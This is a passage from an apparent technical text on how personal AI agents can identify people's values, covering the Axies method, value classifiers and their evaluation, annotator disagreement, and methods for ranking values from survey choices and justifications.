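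In the second phase, consolidation, the group combines its lists. Three people with 11 values each have 33 values between them and 528 possible pairs to compare. The program starts with the most similar pairs, since merging them early removes many later comparisons. The person who wrote each value explains it to the others, using the justifications that prompted it if necessary. The group then merges the two values, rewords them to make the difference clearer, or leaves them as they are. Finally, the group writes a defining goal for each value, which states what a person who holds it wants. For economic prosperity, one group wrote "Being able to pay and afford what you need."

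Farthest-first traversal suits this task because it shows annotators unusual opinions early, whereas a random sample would mostly repeat the common ones. But it relies on vectors that reflect a text's subject as well as its values. Two complaints about wind turbines, one about the view and one about the cost, may have similar vectors because both mention turbines. An annotator who has seen the first may then stop before the program shows them the second.

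### The lists that two groups produced

Liscio and colleagues tested Axies with 80 people. Six of them, all researchers working on topics related to values, formed two groups of three. Each group used machine translations of the Dutch answers to make a list of values for each survey. Exploring one survey took each annotator a little over an hour on average, and consolidation took the group another 105 to 120 minutes. One list therefore took about nine person-hours.

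| Survey | Group | Values |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1 | Well-being, safety, economic prosperity, being social, enjoyment, fairness, feasibility, nuclear family, autonomy, care, control |
| COVID-19 | 2 | Mental health, safety and health, economic security, acceptance of misbehaviour, pleasure, conformity, equality, belonging to a group, autonomy |
| Energy | 1 | Community, distributional justice, distrust, effectiveness, energy independence, equal opportunities, guidance, innovation, landscape preservation, planning for rainy days, regional benefits, representation, support, sustainability |
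| Energy | 2 | Community, fairness, free market economy, freedom, inevitability, initiative, involvement, local benefit, nature and landscape, organisational leadership, support, technical reliability, technological innovation |

An agent that looked only for freedom and safety would miss much of what is in the COVID-19 lists. Both groups found similar values (autonomy and safety), but they also found values related to company, pleasure and making a living.

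Liscio and colleagues conclude that Axies produces consistent lists of values no matter which group applies it. To test this, they had crowd workers label 100 justifications from each survey, with three workers per justification for each list. A label counted if at least two of the three chose it. For each pair of values, one from each group's list, they then divided the number of justifications with both labels by the number with at least one. Every value overlapped with at least one value on the other group's list.

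This is a weak test, because a single shared justification is enough to pass it. If workers attached two unrelated values to 20 justifications each, about 4 of the 100 would get both by chance, giving an overlap of 4/36 ≈ 0.11. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that they could not analyse consistency statistically. The names also differ in ways that would matter to an agent. Although the survey was about renewable energy, only the first group's energy list includes sustainability and energy independence.

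The energy survey allows another comparison, because a separate team identified the 18 values mentioned earlier by reading the survey's justifications by hand. They found cost-effectiveness most often, with 509 mentions. Neither Axies list has a value named after cost, although "effectiveness" or "free market economy" may cover it. Axies does not account for how often people mention something, so its users should count mentions afterwards. Nobody had yet properly compared Axies with manual work when Liscio, Jonker and Murukannaiah summarised the results in *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, and they name this as a next step.

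### General or context-specific values

The other experiments compared the Axies lists with Schwartz's ten values. Two graduate students with a background in technology and policy rated every value from 1 to 5 by how much it would help a policy-maker to know citizens' preferences about it, without knowing which list the value came from. In the energy context, the energy values scored far higher than Schwartz's. Across all possible pairings of an energy value with one of Schwartz's, the share in which the energy value scored higher minus the share in which it scored lower was 0.92. For the COVID-19 values in their own context, the figure was 0.66. The gap was smaller there probably because a lockdown affects most of life, so more of Schwartz's values are relevant. Some values, including fairness, suited both contexts, and a few, such as representation, scored below 3 even in their own context.

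Axies did less well on comprehensibility. Seventy-two crowd workers each rated the clarity of the values on one list, and each value received at least ten ratings. About 81% of the Axies values averaged 4 or more out of 5, but Schwartz's values were significantly clearer than the Axies values for energy and about as clear as those for COVID-19. The least clear value was distrust, defined as the goal that governments and large companies should not solve problems on citizens' behalf. Workers could tell values on the same list apart about equally well for Axies and Schwartz. Liscio and colleagues conjecture that laypeople would find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction. They have not tested this directly, and these ratings count somewhat against it.

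When workers used the lists to label justifications, they attached Axies values more often than Schwartz's and agreed with one another more. With Schwartz's list, average agreement was poor, and only two of the ten values reached a fair level. But agreement was low for all the lists, and the comparison favours Axies because its values came from the same surveys as the justifications. The Axies lists for energy were also longer than Schwartz's, which gave workers more labels to attach. Length can't explain the result for COVID-19, where the Axies lists had 11 and 9 values.

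A context-specific list is therefore the better choice for a single subject on which many people have written, mainly because readers can recognise its values in the text. It may also help to predict what people choose, but this is less certain. The Axies experiments did not test this, though Liscio and colleagues cite a study of aggressive driving by van den Berg and colleagues as evidence that it can.

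A general list of values is more useful to an agent that handles groceries, travel and email, because the agent can apply what it learns in one task to the next. It could use both general and specific lists by filing each specific value under one of Schwartz's values and setting its starting weight from the user's profile. However, the two lists match only loosely. In the crowd workers' labels, universalism and self-direction each corresponded to several energy values, while tradition and stimulation corresponded to almost none.

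### Other ways to find the values

In value sensitive design, a family of methods for building human values into technology, designers meet the people a technology will affect and use scenarios, cards, photographs or videos to get them talking. Liscio mentions a study by Tuomela and colleagues, who used sensory ethnography, which pays close attention to people's sensory experience of daily life, to identify the values of people with a smart home energy system. A moderator can ask what someone meant, which isn't possible with methods that work from finished text. But somebody has to run each session, so the approach suits a household or a hospital ward much better than a country.

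At the other extreme, a program can extract the list of values from text with hardly any human reading. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the program converts texts into vectors and groups similar ones into clusters, and a person then names each cluster. It also cites the warning that such lists can reproduce cultural and social biases in the data, and therefore need validation and stability checks. One simple check is to split the texts at random and see whether both halves yield the same values.

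Language models can now read the texts themselves. *Values in the Wild* (2025) gave a model a conversation between a user and a chatbot and asked it to name the values the user had expressed, in one to four words each, without a list to choose from. The model was told to ignore users who only wanted technical help or had pasted in text they did not write, and to answer "none" where no value was clear. Schmer-Galunder, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) also extract varied statements of value from texts automatically. Asking without a list can turn up values that no theory contains, but it also returns "thrift", "saving money" and "value for money" as separate entries, which somebody still has to consolidate.

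In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Brigola (2024) combined people and language models in a method called VIVE and applied it to Telegram messages by Ukrainian refugees and displaced people. The Netherlands Red Cross had collected the messages as feedback on a humanitarian programme. People and software first identified the values that mattered in this setting, and a language model then looked for them in the messages. The models were significantly more accurate when they had a description of each value than when they had only its name, which supports spending effort on keywords and defining goals, as in Axies. Three leading models did about equally well. These results measure how well a model recognises values already on the list, so they don't show that the list was complete.

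Two newer systems use language models to make an existing theory easier to apply. Ossowski (2025) describes Value Lens, in which a model drafts a formal description of the values in an established theory, experts check the draft, and a model then looks for those values in text. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (de la Cruz Fernández, 2026) presents a system that also builds its descriptions from a theory's founding texts, so a user can swap one theory for another. Both systems still rely on a ready-made list, so if the theory has no value that covers the view across the fields, neither will add one.

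Axies shows its annotators only some of the justifications because people read slowly. A language model can go through all 59,461 COVID-19 justifications, which removes the risk that annotators miss a rare value because the program never shows it to them. The model could propose values along with the justifications behind each, and people could use their nine hours to decide which of these values are real, distinct and relevant. They should read a sample of the justifications before they see the model's proposals, or they may just accept the model's categories.

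One household will never write thousands of justifications for its grocery choices, so a personal agent has to take most of its list of values from other people and let the household add to it.

### Whose values end up on the list

One objection to Axies is that a few annotators decide for many people. All six in the experiment were highly educated, lived in the Netherlands and were between 20 and 35, and four were computer scientists. Liscio and colleagues reply that the values come from what citizens wrote, that annotators have to defend their interpretations to one another during consolidation, and that using two groups reduces the effect of individual judgement. The first point is a good one, but the other two help less than they might, because people with similar backgrounds can share the same blind spots. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Will Annotators Disagree?*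 that when several annotators label the values in an argument, merging their labels into one can hide disagreement. A group could instead keep a value that only one member sees and mark it as disputed. It could also show the draft list to some of the citizens and ask what is missing.

Values that matter to a minority can be lost at several stages. The people who hold them may not answer the survey, or may answer without giving reasons. Annotators may merge a rare value into a common one. Even a complete survey of residents can miss a group whose situation is different. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that their COVID-19 lists may not capture the values of healthcare providers.

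The largest loss in the energy survey came after identification, when Liscio and colleagues dropped "necessity" and every value with fewer than 250 mentions. This reduced the list from 18 values to 5. The removed values account for 53% of all mentions and include participation (196 mentions), the fair distribution of benefits and burdens (185) and trust (112). Liscio and colleagues explain that they wanted to demonstrate their ranking methods on a manageable example, not give a full account of what residents value. That is a fair reason for an experiment, but an agent acting for one resident should not apply such a threshold, because how often a population mentions a value is weak evidence of how much it matters to the people who hold it.

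A short list of values still has practical advantages. Going from 5 values to 18 raises the number of possible rankings from 541 to more than three billion billion. Comparing every pair takes 10 questions for 5 values and 153 for 18. A program that labels new justifications also has few examples of rare values to learn from. The 18 values received 4,433 mentions in all, or about five for each person who wrote anything, which is too few to rank all 18 for any one person.

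A long list of values is easier to handle if the agent does not use all of it at once. *EAVIT* (2025) takes a similar approach to labelling the values in a text. A small model first identifies the values that are almost certainly present and those that are almost certainly absent, and a large language model then decides only the doubtful ones. An agent could likewise keep all 18 values available but rank only the four or five that a given resident has mentioned, leaving each of the others unranked until it comes up.

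### How a bad list shows itself

Missing values are the easiest fault to find in the list. Before anyone draws it up, the organisers can set aside some justifications, say 200, and later try to label them with the values on the list. If 30 of them give a clear reason that fits none of these values, the list is incomplete, and reading those 30 will usually show what is missing. Justifications that give no real reason, such as "good plan", aren't evidence of a missing value.

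If two values overlap too much, readers will disagree about which one applies. Crowd workers gave tradition and conformity only 1.67 out of 5 for how easily they could tell them apart, compared with 5 for self-direction and conformity. A team that finds two values hard to tell apart should merge them or rewrite their definitions, because an agent that confuses them will report a preference between them that the person may not have.

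Some entries are not values. "Necessity" had 431 mentions in the energy survey, the fourth most of any entry, and was described as the view that certain steps are necessary for sustainable energy. That is a belief about means, so Liscio and colleagues were right to leave it out. "Inevitability" and "feasibility" on the Axies lists look doubtful for the same reason. A quick test is whether a person could sensibly put the item above another value when the two conflict. Someone can put landscape above cost, but it is hard to see what putting necessity above landscape would mean.

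Other faults in the list of values appear only when it is used. A policy-maker may find that knowing citizens' preferences about a value would not change any decision, as with the Axies values that scored below 3. Or users may keep explaining their choices in terms that fit none of the agent's labels. The agent should then extend the list before it revises anyone's ranking.

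## Classifying the values in what a person says

Once an agent has a list of values, it must identify which of them each justification expresses. This is a multi-label classification task, because one text can express several values or none. If the list is cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, and self-determination, a classifier gives each text three digits in that order, with 1 for a value the text expresses and 0 for one it doesn't. "It saves money and we decide for ourselves" becomes (1, 0, 1), and "good plan" becomes (0, 0, 0).

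The sentence "Turbines at sea cost more, but we keep our view" is harder to label because the writer mentions cost only to set it aside. The correct row is (1, 1, 0) if a label means that the text mentions the value, but (0, 1, 0) if it means that the value supports the writer's choice. The team has to choose one definition before labelling starts. The sentence also ranks landscape above cost, which neither row records.

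### How to score a classifier

Researchers usually score classifiers by F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose people have read 100 justifications and labelled 40 with cost-effectiveness and 4 with tradition. A classifier labels 50 of the texts with cost-effectiveness, 32 of them correctly, and none with tradition. Its precision for cost-effectiveness is 32/50 = 0.64, its recall is 32/40 = 0.80, and its F1 is 0.71. Its F1 for tradition is 0.

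Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each value, here 0.36. Micro F1 counts all labels together, which gives common values more weight. The classifier attached 50 labels, of which 32 were correct, and people had given 44, so micro F1 is 0.68. Micro F1 can therefore be respectable even if the classifier never detects one of the values. Both scores measure only agreement with the labels that people gave.

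### Word lists, trained models and prompts

The traditional method is to count words. A value lexicon lists words associated with each value, such as "safe" and "protect" for security, and a program counts how often they occur in a text. Ponizovskiy and colleagues published a lexicon for Schwartz's values in 2020. Counting words takes little computing power, and anyone can see why a text received its label. But it can wrongly count "a safe investment" towards security and miss the value implied by "My mother sits alone all day", which contains no value word. Programs that compare the meanings of words as well as their exact forms detect more of the values in a text. Even so, anyone applying a lexicon to a new subject has to find the words that matter there and delete the ones that mislead.

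A trained classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled. Liscio cites several experiments in which this worked better than lexicons. The main expense is the labelling. For example, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 5,211 social media posts from 1,079 people, who were each paid $15 an hour for about an hour's work, or roughly $16,000 in all. Trained classifiers typically err by relying on words that happened to go with a value in the training texts. A classifier trained on texts about driving may link safety to speed limits and seat belts, and so miss it in texts about a pandemic, where safety means masks and distance.

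The newest method is to ask a large language model which values on a list apply to a text. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that reads both images and text to rate how strongly a post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use a coarser scale, with 1 if a value is central or clearly implied, 0.5 if there is a partial signal, and 0 otherwise. Prompting needs no training labels, and changing the list only requires new definitions. Its typical error is harder to spot than a lexicon's. The model applies one plausible reading of each value to everyone, but people in a given context may mean something different.

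For a new context with its own list of values, prompting a language model is the obvious place to start in 2026, because nobody will have labelled the thousands of texts needed to train a classifier on values such as "landscape preservation". The effort saved on labelling training data should go into checking the model's labels.

### What a trained classifier lost on a new topic

Liscio's thesis tests how well a classifier trained on one subject works on another. The experiments, first published in 2022 and 2023, used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments still carefully measure what happens when the subject changes.

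The data came from the Moral Foundation Twitter Corpus, a set of 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, the MeToo movement, Hurricane Sandy, and hate speech. The labels follow moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop. The theory pairs five virtues with five vices, such as care with harm and authority with subversion. Between three and eight people labelled each tweet. A label counted if at least half of them chose it, and tweets with no such label were classed as "nonmoral".

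Liscio set aside each topic in turn as the new one and trained the classifier in four ways. The scores are averages over the seven rounds.

| Training | New topic, micro F1 | New topic, macro F1 | Other six, micro F1 | Other six, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other six topics only | 0.648 | 0.451 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| New topic only | 0.731 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.307 |
| Other six, then the new topic | 0.742 | 0.542 | 0.662 | 0.549 |
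| All seven together | 0.735 | 0.533 | 0.733 | 0.662 |

A classifier that had never seen the new topic scored about 0.09 lower on both measures than one that had trained on the other six topics and then on the new one. The gap varied a lot by topic. For Hurricane Sandy, micro F1 was 0.492 without training on the topic and 0.667 with it. On the hate speech tweets, the classifier trained only on the other topics reached 0.839, but labelling every tweet "nonmoral" would have scored 0.922.

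After training on the other six topics, the classifier needed only a tenth of the new topic's tweets, about 500, to do as well as one trained only on the new topic with nine tenths of its tweets. But the extra training made it worse at the old topics, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. When it trained on most of the new topic's tweets, its macro F1 on the other six topics fell from 0.661 to 0.549. The main change was that it overlooked values more often. Tweets that expressed a value but were labelled "nonmoral" made up 26% of its errors on the old topics before the extra training and 39% afterwards.

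Liscio also compared the classifier's errors with the individual annotators' labels. On an unseen topic, at least one annotator had chosen the classifier's label in about 60% of the errors, and Liscio concludes that most errors are not severe. This is partly right, because some of the errors were defensible readings. If two of five annotators saw loyalty in a tweet and no label reached half the votes, the official answer was "nonmoral", and a classifier that answered "loyalty" was marked wrong. But one vote out of four may also be a mistake. It is more informative to compare this result with the one after the classifier had also trained on the new topic, when the share rose to 79%. The classifier's errors on an unseen topic were therefore harder to defend as well as more frequent.

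### Comparing the words behind the labels

*What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tomea, a method for finding out why a classifier's performance changes with the topic. Tomea takes two classifiers trained on different topics and compares the words they rely on.

Tomea first measures how much each word contributes to a label. It uses SHAP, a standard technique that removes words from a text in different combinations and records how the predicted likelihood of the label changes. Tomea adds up a word's contributions over all the tweets on a topic, merges forms such as "cheat" and "cheated", and rescales the totals so that they are comparable between topics. For each value, this produces a list of words with their impacts. If the lists for topics A and B have n words in common, with impacts **a** and **b**, the distance between the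 topics for that value is

m = ‖**a** − **b**‖ / n,

where ‖**a** − **b**‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two sets of impacts. The overall distance between the topics is the square root of the sum of the ten squared values of m, one for each virtue and vice.

Some words had a similar effect across topics. "Equality" had a high impact on fairness in both the All Lives Matter tweets (21.9) and the Black Lives Matter tweets (27.7). The effect of other words varied by topic. "Treason" had a high impact on betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets (24.6) but a low one in the All Lives Matter tweets (2.6), and "embarrassing" indicated degradation in tweets about the Baltimore protests but had no effect in those about Hurricane Sandy.

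Liscio and colleagues asked 159 crowd workers to look at the top ten words for a value in three topics and judge which two topics were more alike. The workers' answers correlated with Tomea's distances at 0.4 overall, but the correlation ranged from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity. A classifier trained for one topic also tended to do better on another when Tomea's distance between them was smaller (a correlation of −0.79).

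This second result is weaker evidence about unseen topics than it seems. Before its final round of training on the seventh topic, each classifier had already trained on the other six, which were the topics used to test it. The correlation may reflect forgetting more than performance on new topics. For the Baltimore protests and hate speech, where few tweets expressed any value, the correlation was reversed.

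Tomea is most useful for finding errors that an average score hides. Liscio and colleagues warn that extra training data can raise average performance while introducing critical mistakes, especially when the new topic concerns a minority group. For example, words such as "overthrow" and "mayhem" strongly influenced the subversion label in the All Lives Matter tweets. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, the influential words included "encourage" and "defiance", because people there often approved of subversion.

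If a city council used a classifier trained on the first set of tweets to summarise what Black Lives Matter supporters want, the classifier would tend to overlook calls for peaceful defiance and find subversion mainly where someone mentions mayhem. These errors would give the council a distorted picture of the protesters but barely lower the classifier's micro F1 score, because subversion accounts for only 303 of about 5,900 labels in the Black Lives Matter tweets. A classifier that missed every case of subversion and made no other mistake would still score 0.97.

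### From shared tasks to checks against individual readers

In 2023 and 2024, researchers could compare their classifiers on the same labelled texts in a shared task called ValueEval. The organisers used more than 9,000 arguments in the first edition. Their list, adapted from Schwartz, has 54 narrow values, such as "be creative" and "have a safe country", in 20 groups. Most teams trained models on the labelled texts, though one team in 2024 compared training with prompting. Epstein and colleagues object to this line of work's assumption that each text has one correct set of values.

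Recent work has compared prompted models' labels with those of several human readers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite two papers on re-ordering social media feeds by value, the one by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues and a 2026 paper by Kolluri and colleagues. Poole and Jahanbakhsh report that the model's labels in these papers agreed with the human consensus at a higher rate than individual annotators agreed. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's own check, 51 people and a model rated how strongly chatbot answers expressed six values, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.48.

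A prompted model did worse when Epstein and colleagues compared models with individual readers. They took posts from the feeds of 281 users of X in the United States and asked each reader to rate 30 of them on Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6. The table shows how closely various predictions matched one reader's ratings of a post.

| Prediction of one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
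|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after training on 600 posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

The two sets of findings are compatible. Averaging over readers cancels out much of what is peculiar to each, so a model that captures the common reading can match the average well and still match any one person badly. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better at the common reading, but even that model could not match two readers who disagree unless it knew something about each of them.

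The correlations also understate how much readers agree, so the order of the rows is more informative than the numbers. Most ratings were 0, and if one reader sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

Some disagreement came from the readers' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how much a reader cared about the value helped predict how strongly they saw it in posts. In other cases, readers noticed different parts of the same post. When an American football player publicly thanked a fourth-grade teacher, one reader saw caring and dependability and another saw achievement, and neither reading was a mistake.

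Epstein and colleagues adjusted the model to a reader by asking 25 extra questions about particular posts, such as how much a post reflects tradition. They chose the questions on which 51 people in an earlier study had differed most. A second program used the reader's answers and the trained model's ratings to predict how that reader would rate a new post. The adjustment changed the ratings most for humility, caring and dependability, which were also the values readers disagreed about most.

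### Five readers and fifty justifications

Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, found even less agreement in justifications from the energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân. Five computer science students each labelled the same 50 justifications with the ValueEval list. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is how often the annotators agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For values it was 0.0144. If chance alone produced agreement on 80% of decisions, for example, these students would have agreed on 80.3%. They agreed much better about the topic of a justification (0.51), so they were not labelling carelessly across the board.

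People in general may still be able to agree on the values in a text. Only one of the five students was familiar with labelling values, and the instructions encouraged them to follow their own perspective. The list may also have contributed to the disagreement, since the crowd workers in the Axies experiments agreed more with lists made for the subject than with Schwartz's. But training and better definitions probably wouldn't remove all the disagreement, since some remained among the readers in Epstein and colleagues' study, who had to pass a training exercise first.

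Dobrinoiu and colleagues then tested whether a language model could predict each student's labels. Given only the justification and the list of values, the model had an average F1 of 0.217 over the five students. The prompt was the same for every student, so the model could not predict how their labels differed.

In other versions, the prompt also included the student's labels for the justification's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT). Some of these prompts added similar justifications with the same student's labels, including the values. With all four dimensions and nine such examples, F1 averaged 0.35, and all five students' scores improved. With one dimension at a time and the same number of examples, F1 stayed between 0.22 and 0.25. The single-dimension prompts also showed the student's value labels, so those labels alone do not explain the gain. The study did not test a prompt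 with only the value labels, which would have been a useful comparison.

The study is small, and its model, with 8 billion parameters, was far from the strongest available in 2025. To predict which values a person sees in a text, the method needs that person's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for the same text, and anyone willing to provide those could label the values directly.

### Whose reading is correct

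If five readers find different values in a justification, a majority vote still yields a label, but it may be wrong. For value inference, the best label is the one that matches what the writer meant, because the agent is trying to learn how the writer ranks their values. Suppose someone rejects a heat pump and writes "we've always had gas here". Five readers might all choose tradition and still be wrong, because the writer only wanted to avoid the trouble of a renovation.

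None of the studies above had writers label their own texts. The personalised models of Epstein and colleagues and of Dobrinoiu and colleagues predict how a particular reader will interpret somebody else's words. This is the right goal for a social media feed, where the reader's experience matters. An agent that adopted the same goal when reading its user's justifications would learn to interpret them as an annotator would.

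Authors can also be wrong about the values in their own texts. They may define a value differently from the list, and if Haidt is right about moral choices, they may not know why they chose as they did. Readers' interpretations can be legitimate too. If most people hear a politician's speech as an appeal to tradition, that is a fact about its public effect, whatever the politician intended.

A sensible compromise is to treat readers' labels as evidence of what the author meant and to keep every vote. Liscio suggests training classifiers on the full spread of annotations instead of the majority label. The agent could then distinguish a justification that all five readers labelled "landscape" from one that only two did, and avoid drawing firm conclusions from the second. A personal agent can also resolve a doubtful label more easily than a survey team can, because the author is its user and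 can clarify it in a few words.

### Testing a classifier before using it in a new context

A good score on tweets or last year's survey is weak evidence that a classifier will work on this year's survey. The team should draw a random sample of texts from the new context, perhaps 200, and have at least three readers label them separately, without seeing the classifier's output. They should also ask some of the writers what they meant. If the readers barely agree, any F1 score against their majority label is close to meaningless, and the team should first find out whether the definitions or the texts are too vague.

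A random sample will contain few examples of rare values. If a value occurs in ten texts and the classifier finds eight, its true recall could plausibly be from about 50% to 94%. If it finds 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Epstein and colleagues dealt with rare values by having a prompted model make a rough first pass through the posts, then adding posts in which it had detected them. A team that does the same should score the extra texts separately, because they don't show how common each value is. Texts in which the first pass missed a value will also be underrepresented among them.

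The team should report F1 for each value and compare the classifier with two baselines. One is a program that always gives the most common answer, a comparison that would have exposed the problem with the hate speech tweets. The other is a human reader, scored against the remaining readers. If the classifier matches the readers about as well as they match one another, it is roughly as good as an extra annotator.

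Small edits to the texts can show whether the classifier depends on the topic. If it labels "the turbines would ruin the view" as landscape, it should give "the solar panels would ruin the view" the same label. It should not count "I don't care what it costs" as support for cost-effectiveness. For a trained classifier, the team can also list the most influential words for each value, as Tomea does, and ask someone who knows the context whether those words make sense.

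Finally, someone should read the classifier's errors, starting with those for rare values and for groups the training texts may have left out. It helps to decide beforehand which errors would be unacceptable, since missing a value and inferring one that isn't there can lead to different rankings. If the classifier fails, a few hundred labelled texts from the new context may be enough to fix a trained model, and clearer definitions or a few examples may fix a prompt. The team then needs to repeat the test on fresh texts, and on the old contexts if the classifier is still used there.

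## Estimating a ranking from choices and justifications

Once someone has labelled the values in a person's justifications, an agent can use both the labels and the person's choices to estimate how that person ranks those values. The two often suggest different rankings. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) asks which is more important, "what one does (or chooses) or what one says", and mostly gives priority to what one says. Liscio and colleagues extended this work using data from the energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân, in which residents divided 100 points among six options and could explain each choice.

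Liscio and colleagues compare five methods. Method C uses only choices, and method M uses only justifications, which they call motivations. Methods TB, MC and MO start from the choices and use the justifications to correct them. In his thesis, Liscio calls M, MC and MO J, JC and JO instead. Liscio and colleagues have published their code.

### The value-option matrix

Every method except M requires information about which values each option serves. The value-option matrix, VO, contains this information, with a row for each value and a column for each option. A cell is 1 if the value is relevant to the option for the person in question, and 0 otherwise.

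Liscio and colleagues start with the same matrix for every resident, because they don't yet know which values a particular resident considers relevant to each option, and adjust it later. They enter a 1 wherever at least 20 of the survey's justifications for an option expressed the value. The numbers in brackets are those counts.

| Value | Municipality leads (o1) | Residents do it (o2) | Market decides (o3) | Large-scale sites (o4) | Storage (o5) | Major supplier (o6) |
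|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness (v1) | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape (v2) | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership (v3) | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation (v4) | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
| Self-determination (v5) | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

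The threshold of 20 is a judgement call, and two cells are very close to it. Liscio and colleagues mention other ways to fill in the starting matrix, such as an earlier round of consultation, the participants' own estimates or those of policy-makers. In the experiments for *ValuePilot* (2025), a system that ranks actions by a person's values, participants said which values each action involved. An agent with a single user could ask that user the same question and start from a personal matrix.

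### Rankings from one kind of evidence

Method C assumes that a person's choices fully reflect their values. It gives each value a score by adding up the points that the person gave to the options relevant to it. In matrix form,

U = VO × C,

where C is the column of points and U the column of scores. Take a resident who divides the 100 points as {10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20}.

| Value | Points that count towards it | Score |
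|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 + 0 + 20 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 | 70 |
| Leadership | 10 + 20 + 30 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 10 + 20 + 0 | 30 |

The ranking is therefore v1 ≻ v4 ≻ v2 ≻ v3 ≻ v5, with cost-effectiveness first and cooperation second.

Method M orders the values by how many of the person's justifications express each one, and ignores the points. Suppose this resident explained only the 30 points for the market option, and wrote that companies can build what they like as long as somebody stays in charge. Leadership is the only value expressed in that text, so M puts it first and leaves the other four values tied, whereas C puts leadership fourth.

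### Using justifications to correct the choices

Method TB makes the smallest correction, since it only breaks ties. If two values have the same score and the person's justifications mention only one of them, TB ranks that value higher. For example, points of {30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0} give scores of {100, 90, 80, 80, 70}, so leadership and cooperation tie. If one of the resident's justifications mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, TB puts cooperation third and leadership fourth. TB doesn't change the ranking for the resident with the market option, because that resident's scores all differ.

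Method MC lets justifications override choices. It looks for a value that the person mentions in explaining an option but that ranks below a value they do not mention. MC then assumes that the unmentioned value played no part in this person's support for the option, changes its cell to 0 and recalculates the scores. The resident mentioned leadership for the market option, and cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape all rank above it. Landscape already has a 0 in that column. MC changes the other two cells to 0, so cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose 30 points:

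U = {70, 70, 60, 50, 30}.

Cooperation drops from second place to fourth, and cost-effectiveness now ties with landscape. Leadership moves up only to third, although the resident mentioned no other value.

Liscio and colleagues say in the text that MC removes a value only if no justification mentions it, but their pseudocode omits this check, so anyone implementing MC has to choose between the two versions. Suppose the resident had written that the market keeps costs down and that somebody should still be in charge. Cost-effectiveness ranks above leadership, so the pseudocode would remove cost-effectiveness from the market option even though the resident had just named it. The version in the text makes more sense.

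MC also never adds a value to an option. In Liscio and colleagues' example, a participant supports the storage option and gives cooperation as the reason, but cooperation has a 0 in the storage column. MC removes cost-effectiveness from that column but leaves the 0 for cooperation, so the participant's points for storage still don't count towards cooperation. Changing the 0 to a 1 would easily fix this.

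Method MO compares a person's justifications for different options. Suppose a resident supports the municipality, citing leadership, and also supports residents' own projects, citing self-determination. The starting matrix marks both values as relevant to both options, so the first justification suggests that leadership outranks self-determination, and the second suggests the opposite. MO resolves this conflict by assuming that each value matters only for the option where the resident mentioned it, so it removes self-determination from the municipality's column and leadership from the column for residents' projects.

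MO takes points only from values that the person mentions somewhere. An odd side effect is that, when applied alone, it can only lower those values relative to the ones the person never mentions.

### All three corrections on one resident

Liscio and colleagues also combine the methods in the order MO, MC, TB. Each stage passes its results to the next, and TB comes last because it changes only the ranking, not the matrix.

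To illustrate the combination, suppose the resident with points {10, 20, 30, 20, 0, 20} justified three options instead of one, citing leadership for the municipality, self-determination for residents' own projects, and leadership again for the market.

| Value | Score under C | After MO | After MC | Final place after TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 100 | 40 | Tied second |
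| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 | 40 | Tied second |
| Leadership | 60 | 40 | 40 | First |
| Cooperation | 80 | 80 | 20 | Fifth |
| Self-determination | 30 | 20 | 20 | Fourth |

MO removes self-determination from the municipality's column (10 points) and leadership from the residents' column (20 points). MC then removes the three unmentioned values from all three options the resident explained. This leaves a three-way tie at 40 and a two-way tie at 20. TB ranks leadership and self-determination above the unmentioned values they tie with.

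Method M would have ranked leadership first, self-determination second and the other three values equal last. The combination puts cost-effectiveness and landscape above self-determination because it also counts the 40 points for large-scale sites and for becoming a major supplier, which the resident did not explain. The main advantage of combining the methods is that it uses such choices, while M ignores them. The final ranking would have been the same without MO.

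### Rankings that method C cannot produce

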